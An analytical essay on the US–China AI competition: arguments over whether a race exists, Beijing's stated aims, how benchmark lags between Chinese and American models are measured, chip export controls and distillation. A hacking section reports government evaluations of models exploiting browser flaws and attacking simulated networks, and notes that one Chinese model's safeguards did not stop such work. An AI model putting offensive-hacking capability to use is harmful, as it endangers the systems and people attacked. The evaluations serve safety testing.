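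In October 2026, Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) asked the people who build the models to consider whether their work is pushing humanity towards the brink. He rejects the argument that China must not be first to build such systems, because he thinks neither country nor any company is ready to build them safely. Benton was already moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's warning.

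Staff can resign without a treaty, but resignations raise the problem of unilateral restraint again on a smaller scale. If the most careful people leave, less careful people may replace them, and Chinese labs lose nobody. Bengio acknowledges that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Those who leave could join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes in his letter that it needs more people.

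## The case that there is no single race, and how Beijing describes its aims

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win a race to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman want to prevent one, but other researchers doubt that China is in such a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks American companies are mostly racing each other. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the two countries are competing, but he expects the winner to be the one that uses AI most widely over several decades. If either is right, the United States has more time to be careful than supporters of racing believe.

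### A race among American companies

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he did not see China trying to reach AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks many people who warn of a Chinese rival benefit from doing so through investment, lighter regulation and influence.

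Later that year he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in an essay for The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and the two saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

American companies have cited the threat of China in their lobbying for years. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned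 Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China in every proposal it sent the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan.

This explains why Americans hear so much about a race, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia wants looser ones. Whether Ó hÉigeartaigh is right depends much more on what China is doing than on who benefits in Washington from talk of a race.

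His description of the companies is out of date. Since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, American labs have had close Chinese competitors, whether or not Beijing sought them. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

Washington has not always acted as if it were racing to AGI either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

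### Why spreading AI might matter more than inventing it

Ding's argument is about economic growth. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he writes that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He expects a "diffusion marathon", in which each country spreads AI through its economy with no finish line, while national security officials imagine a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years.

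Ding considers AI a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. Such a technology makes a country powerful mainly by making it richer, which happens only once ordinary businesses use it well. This takes a long time because other inventions and skills have to come first. He told the South China Morning Post (*China vs. USA*, 2026) that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, once engineers had developed steam turbines and other supporting inventions. Britain led in steam power but later lost ground to the United States and Germany. The United States pulled ahead of Japan in the computer age by spreading computers through more of its economy.

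On this view, a country's strength depends more on how many engineers can do good-enough work than on how good its best laboratory is. In an interview with UBS, Ding gave the example of a developer who takes an open-source model, trains it further on an industry's data, and shows a company how to use it.

Ding (2023) thinks China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he split the indicators in a global innovation index for 2020 into two groups. On those that measure invention, such as the quality of top universities, China's average rank was 13.8 and America's was 11.9. On those that measure the spread of technology, such as links between universities and businesses, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. He also cited 2018 figures showing that American firms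 used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms.

These figures are old, and newer evidence is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's estimates that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI in November 2025. China still had about 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) accepts that deployment matters most but concludes that China may already be years ahead, having put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. These counts of users and installations do not settle who is ahead, because they do not measure how much AI increases output. Ding himself gives almost no weight to surveys in which companies report that they are "using AI".

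Several writers give other reasons why a short lead at the frontier might matter little. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes models as increasingly interchangeable. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and a later group of Chinese models came within a few percent of the American ones at about a tenth of the price. The discount has shrunk for the top models, with Kimi K3.1 Pro costing about a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2. Two legal scholars writing for Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily through copying and distillation that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

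Ding's argument has two weak points. He told the Senate himself that it applies less to military power, where being first may deserve more attention. A few months' head start in hacking, for instance, would help a government even if no small business had adopted AI. The argument also relies on past technologies having spread slowly. People had to rebuild factories by hand around electric motors, but AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as rewriting a company's software. Microsoft already calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history. If AI also automates research, as Aschenbrenner expects, the race to build the most advanced systems could be over long before their spread through the economy matters.

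Ding's view implies that a country that wants to lead in AI over the long run has a selfish reason to be careful about safety, which supporters of deregulation miss. He told UBS that accidents helped to hold back nuclear power, and that more prudent regulation in some countries might have led to wider use in the long run. One serious AI failure could likewise put the public off AI for years.

### What Beijing says it wants

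China's official plans are much closer to Ding's view than to Aschenbrenner's. The most detailed is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which Beijing published that August and usually calls AI Plus. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its goals are very practical, such as smarter farm machinery, AI health assistants, help with elder care, and software that handles government paperwork.

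It also called for more than 70% of the relevant market or population to be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have become an "intelligent economy and smart society". The cabinet did not say exactly how officials should measure use, so they could hit the usage targets without much gain in productivity.

AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a mind that matches a person's. In the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and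 the internet.

Beijing's statements for foreign audiences call for both developing AI and controlling it. Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to The Wire China, the plan calls for countries to work together to "fully unleash the potential of AI" while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and to develop global technical standards. A year later, China launched a world AI organisation aimed mainly at developing countries.

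Standing beside President Trump at the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi Jinping said both countries should "ensure that development of AI is always under human control." Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and that this language let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Xi named no limit on what Chinese companies may build, so a government could sincerely say the same while developing AI as fast as it can.

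### Founders with larger ambitions

Some Chinese founders and executives talk much more like their American rivals. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, called AGI his company's destination in a 2024 interview. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

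Chinese scientists disagree more openly than Americans about how to reach AGI. In Silicon Valley, the usual plan is to train larger language models with more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. A country could therefore invest heavily in AGI and spend much of the money on robots.

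The government's documents are also more ambitious than a summary about farm machinery suggests. In AI Plus, the cabinet asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, promises more state finance, and wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". In a follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials want a secure supply of AI technology and an industry among the world's largest. This is the language of national competition, and it fits the 2017 national plan. Xi himself said in 2018 that disruptive innovation could change history (Ding 2024, *The Innovation Fallacy*).

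Competing to lead an important industry is different from racing to build a superintelligence that would dominate everyone else. But Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that the two can lead to some of the same actions. Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy may still subsidise chips, protect their companies and resist limits because they want to stay ahead in a valuable technology.

### What a government race would look like

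A government racing for superintelligence would probably do three things that outsiders could look for: pay for a few enormous training runs, gather scarce chips in a few places, and hide its best work.

China spends a lot on AI, but little of the visible money appears to be aimed at frontier models. The largest public figure, a plan announced by the state-owned Bank of China for 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI and robotics, covers far more than frontier models. Leading Chinese labs also invest much less than American ones. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. That comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because Z.ai is a minor Chinese player, according to Gul, and Alibaba is far richer.

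Low spending is also poor evidence of low ambition. UBS's interview with Ding gives three other explanations: Chinese labs cannot buy enough advanced chips, they have less money, and Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI. Xi has his own reasons to want more chips, and looser American controls were among his main requests on the September visit.

Control over computing power would be stronger evidence, because a government short of chips would have to choose who gets them. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by Beijing to centralise compute. Dozens of companies are still training competing models, which wastes scarce chips if the aim is to reach superintelligence first. The cabinet wants a national computing network, which could make it easier to concentrate resources later. For now, its stated goal in the same part of AI Plus is computing power that is cheap and available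 to all.

The lack of a state project to pool China's chips is good evidence about Beijing's priorities, but much weaker evidence about what Alibaba or DeepSeek would do with more chips. American companies are racing even though their government has not gathered the country's chips into one project either.

Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Moonshot published the weights of both its 2026 flagship models, so American engineers could examine them in detail. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it thought those models were about to decide the balance of power. Beijing has shown some signs of caution. It has reportedly warned leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, where officials might detain them or press them for secrets, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI technology. Both measures would also make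 sense if Beijing were only protecting a valuable industry.

A secret Chinese project could exist, but it would be as hard to hide as the American one that Katzke and Futerman considered. As of December 2026, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants its own chips and AI throughout its economy, and that several companies want AGI, but it does not suggest a national race for superintelligence.

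That could change quickly. In 2024, even Aschenbrenner treated full Chinese mobilisation as still to come. Chinese officials have since begun to treat the hacking capabilities of American models as a threat, and American talk of winning may push them further. China specialist Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety limits.

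## How far Chinese models lag American ones

In early December 2026, the best model released by a Chinese company, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models, according to one broad index. Estimates from other tests of Chinese models that year range from six weeks to eight months. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers measured and when.

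### From a score to a lag in months

Testers measure the lag by counting the days since the release of the first American model that scored at least as well as the best Chinese model.

Raschka measured the lag with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better Chinese open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

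The measured lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out. It is lowest on launch day, which is when most people write about a model. The numbers are also easy to misread. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi reached the American level "within 93 days". It had done so by day 64, or by day 52 if the count stops on October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

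Small differences in the counting rule also affect the measured lag. Raschka counts from when an American model reaches a given score. Epoch AI counts from when American models pass that score, and treats models within one point of each other as equal. If a Chinese model tied with the best American model, Epoch AI would report no lag, while Raschka would count from the day the American model came out.

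All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the American capability that China has just matched. Policymakers usually want to know how long China will take to match what American labs have today. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and warns that any estimate of it is an uncertain forecast. In July 2026 the backward-looking gap was about five months on scaling01's preferred scale. The same trend lines put the forward-looking gap at eleven months, because they projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027.

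### What a gap in points means

Many AI rankings borrow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two scores predicts who will win. Arena, for example, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. If one model is *d* points ahead, its expected share of the votes is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, expressed a 39-point American lead on Arena as "2.7%", which makes a modest lead look negligible. A 39-point lead means the American model should win about 125 votes for every 100 that go to the Chinese one (10^(39/400) ≈ 1.25), or about 56% of comparisons.

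The 2.7% comes from dividing the 39-point lead by a score of about 1,450. This percentage isn't meaningful because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, like the zero in Celsius. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the same 39-point lead would become almost 9%, even though no votes had changed.

CAISI uses a similar scale for tasks that have right answers. Its method, item response theory, comes from school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty based on which tasks the models solve. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

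CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 in the spring and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times better odds. With the testers' margins of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 18. In terms of success rates, the gap looks like this:

| If GPT-5.5 solves a task this often | DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it this often |
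|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

The two models look similar on easy tasks and very different on hard ones. Both scored 96% on PUMaC, a high school mathematics contest, so those scores are little help in judging which is better at difficult tasks.

Epoch AI's ECI is also based on item response theory. Epoch AI explains that, like an Elo score, it has no maximum, and that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general ability. A highly specialised model can score low even if it excels in its own field. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

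### What the testers found

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Epoch AI's data for January 1 to May 28, 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, depending on how the lag is measured. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The average lag was four months under a generous rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the score estimates Epoch AI made from random samples of its data. The lag was six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average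 gap in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year comes to about seven months.

The best Chinese model in those data is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after K2.6, scored 159.4. For Kimi K3, the model that shocked Washington in July, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5 from early results. That put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind American models, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that this is exactly where the trend of earlier Chinese models would have put it.

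CAISI generally estimates a longer lag. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at the time, was behind GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. In April 2026 it rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, the new Chinese leader, level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so its results deserve scrutiny. But in the DeepSeek test it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

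### Hacking

Cyberattack ability has been tested the most carefully. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps.

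That month AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together, and it did much worse than the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in exploiting them. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

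The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it in none of its 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 on average.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack shows only that a model can break into small, badly protected systems.

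These tests compare the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, which would normally block much of this work. K3's own safeguards did not stop it. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

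It is harder to say how many months K3 was behind. Earlier in July, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench, so K3 probably still scored below a model that was almost three months old. The two sets of runs are not quite comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI takes Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June 2026, although it is not Anthropic's most capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so it was about four months behind at launch, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since the summer.

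This lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. After a new cyberattack capability first appears in a closed American model, they have roughly that long before anyone can download a model with a similar capability.

### Artificial Analysis

The index journalists quote most often is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the best Chinese models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Willison reported that on October 23 Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI then released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by December 4 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes.

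The firm changes the tests behind this index from version to version, so scores from different months are hard to compare. K3.1 Pro's score of 55 in October does not show that it is weaker than K3, which scored 57 in July. Even so, the gap grew from three points to more than eleven in six weeks, which is a good reason not to base policy on any one month's ranking.

The main estimates in months are these:

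| Chinese or open-weight model | Tester and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to about December 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 months on average (6 on a stricter rule) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months |
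| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, unofficial ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 95 days when the weights came out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 64 days on November 4, 93 on December 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI, hacking | About 4 months at launch |

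### Why the estimates disagree

One blogger calculated that Kimi K3 lagged American models in July by six weeks on one measure and five months on another. The estimates differ partly because developers can train for tests they have seen. They may do this deliberately, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident. Private tests are harder to prepare for.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how the measured lag depends on the benchmarks used. It was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which are private. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but when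 CAISI tested it on PortBench, it scored 42%, far below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected the same of Kimi K3. Its unevenness suggested to him that Moonshot had tuned it for benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but independent evidence supports his view. According to scaling01, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI also gives weaker results on private tests as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

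This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Moonshot AI's K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private. K3 scored 1,543 and Fable 5 scored 1,574. If the usual Elo formula applies, that 31-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons between them, and it is smaller than the 39-point lead in Stanford's report.

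The gap depends at least as much on the kind of work. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested hacking or very long documents. Moonshot is entitled to show what K3 does well, but readers take a lead on most benchmarks to mean a lead overall, and K3 was far behind the leading models in hacking.

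Chinese models also have weak spots within coding, which is supposed to be one of their strengths. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built a test of 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgment, such as noticing when technically correct code shouldn't be shipped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, GPT-6 Astra 31.1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below Kimi. The American lead on this test comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and anyone comparing only by country would miss how far Google is behind them.

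### Cost and effort

Nearly all these comparisons leave out price, and their results would differ if every model had the same budget. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

The extra attempts would help a lot if the weaker model fails through bad luck, but if it can't do one of the steps at all, 70 attempts are no better than one. A model that succeeds once in ten tries, as K3 did on the simulated company network, has about a 65% chance of at least one success in another ten.

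However, the discount on the most capable Chinese models is shrinking. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. The Chinese models closest to the American ones are no longer the very cheap ones, so people who say Chinese models are "nearly as good" and people who say they are "far cheaper" are often talking about different models.

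Results also depend on how hard the testers try. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used the answer format that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve open models' performance and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. A determined user with months to work would get better results than a government tester with a few days. This applies to American models too, so it is hard to know which country's models the tests underestimate more.

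### Models the public cannot use

The table measures every lag from the date of a public release. If an American lab had an equally good model earlier and kept it private, the true lag is longer.

Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much longer. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from February 24, 2026, a limited group of organisations from April 7, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. scaling01 puts the two at about 161 and 160 on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so it's reasonable to assume that China had publicly reached this level by October 23. The lag is then:

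- four and a half months, counting from the public release
- six and a half months, counting from the limited release
- about eight months, counting from the first use inside Anthropic

The choice of starting date nearly doubles the estimated lag. The last figure is probably too high, because Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before selling it, and nobody outside the company knows how long. It is also unclear whether the version Anthropic's staff used in February was as good as the one announced in April.

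Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview, so counting that private model did not change K3's backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview does matter for the forward-looking gap, because the best American model in existence is further ahead than the best one on sale. scaling01 suspects that much of K3's apparent catching up in July happened because American labs were holding back their strongest models. If so, the lag between public models shrinks whenever American companies become more cautious about releases, even if Chinese labs have gained no ground.

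### Has the lag shrunk?

The lag has shrunk since 2024. The best evidence comes from testers who measured it more than once in roughly the same way, because differences between testers' estimates mostly reflect their methods. On the Progress Index, Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June 2026. AISI's fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

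Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models, by contrast, show a growing lag. These models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. But for part of the earlier period, the leading open models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was only 71 days behind in 2024 by Raschka's count. The gap between open and closed models could therefore have grown after Meta fell back, even as Chinese models caught up.

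Since the summer of 2026 the lag has fluctuated more than it has shrunk. Axios wrote in July that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, and that K3 had ended the lead. The upper half of that range looked out of date by then, but the only evidence that the lead was gone came from front-end coding and a few other specialities. A fair estimate for December 2026 is a lag of about three months on broad public tests and four to six months on hacking and the harder private tests. Counting unreleased American models would add a few months.

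Chinese progress has still been faster than some forecasters expected. In July, scaling01 projected from trend lines that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have matched it in October, though on a different index from the one used in the forecast.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models that do not reason at length. A four-month lag equals almost 5 points at the faster rate and 2 at the slower one. If AI progress keeps speeding up, China could stay four months behind while the practical advantage of being first grows. AISI can therefore report both that the gap has held and that openly available models have become much more dangerous.

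Better data could settle most of the disagreement:

- Official ECI scores for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so that nobody has to estimate them from other indexes.
- CAISI's full set of tests, including PortBench, run on K3.1 Pro and on the American models of November 2026 with the same settings.
- The same comparison with a fixed budget in dollars for each task.
- Lags averaged over every day of the year, so that launch days do not dominate.
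- The dates on which labs in both countries first had each model working internally. American companies could give these to CAISI in confidence. Chinese companies have little reason to, so this part of the gap will probably stay uncertain.

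## What widens and narrows the gap: chips, distillation, efficiency and money

A lag of three to six months is short for companies that have so much less computing power than their rivals. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead. Chinese labs must be making up the difference somehow, perhaps by copying American models, getting more out of each chip, or using more chips than outsiders realise. Each explanation calls for a different American response.

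### Four years of chip controls

The October 2022 export rule stopped Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections between chips, the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell there for about a year. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 H800s. The Commerce Department restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024 the department also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which all advanced AI chips need, including Huawei's.

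The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, decided in July to allow them, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. This was a large concession, because the H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20.

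Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone shipping advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

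"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A company could easily run Kimi K3 on 760 H100s. But at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would take about a year to do 10^25 operations and more than ten years to do 10^26. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips at one foreign site to serve some customers, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

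The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Moonshot, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Because the measured lag grows between releases, doubling the interval would add about three months to the average lag, even if each new model came as close to the American ones as before. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm while the government is still taking comments on the rule, but it also has a reason to play the harm down to reassure investors.

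### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's records of large AI computing clusters from May 2025 show about three-quarters of the world's capacity in the United States and 15% in China. These records are old and cover only a small part of the world's clusters. They also count chips by location, so a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese company counts as Malaysian. The New York Times reported that a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

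Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could make more chips every year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. If the forecast is right, Chinese labs will depend more on imported, rented and smuggled chips in 2027 than they do now, just as Washington makes renting harder. But the forecast leaves out the chips China already has and those made by other Chinese companies, and Nvidia sells to the whole world, so 4% is not the ratio of Chinese to American computing power.

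### What distillation can and cannot transfer

To distil a model, a developer writes many questions or tasks and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The developer keeps the best answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Customers of Claude and GPT normally see only the finished text, which contains much less information.

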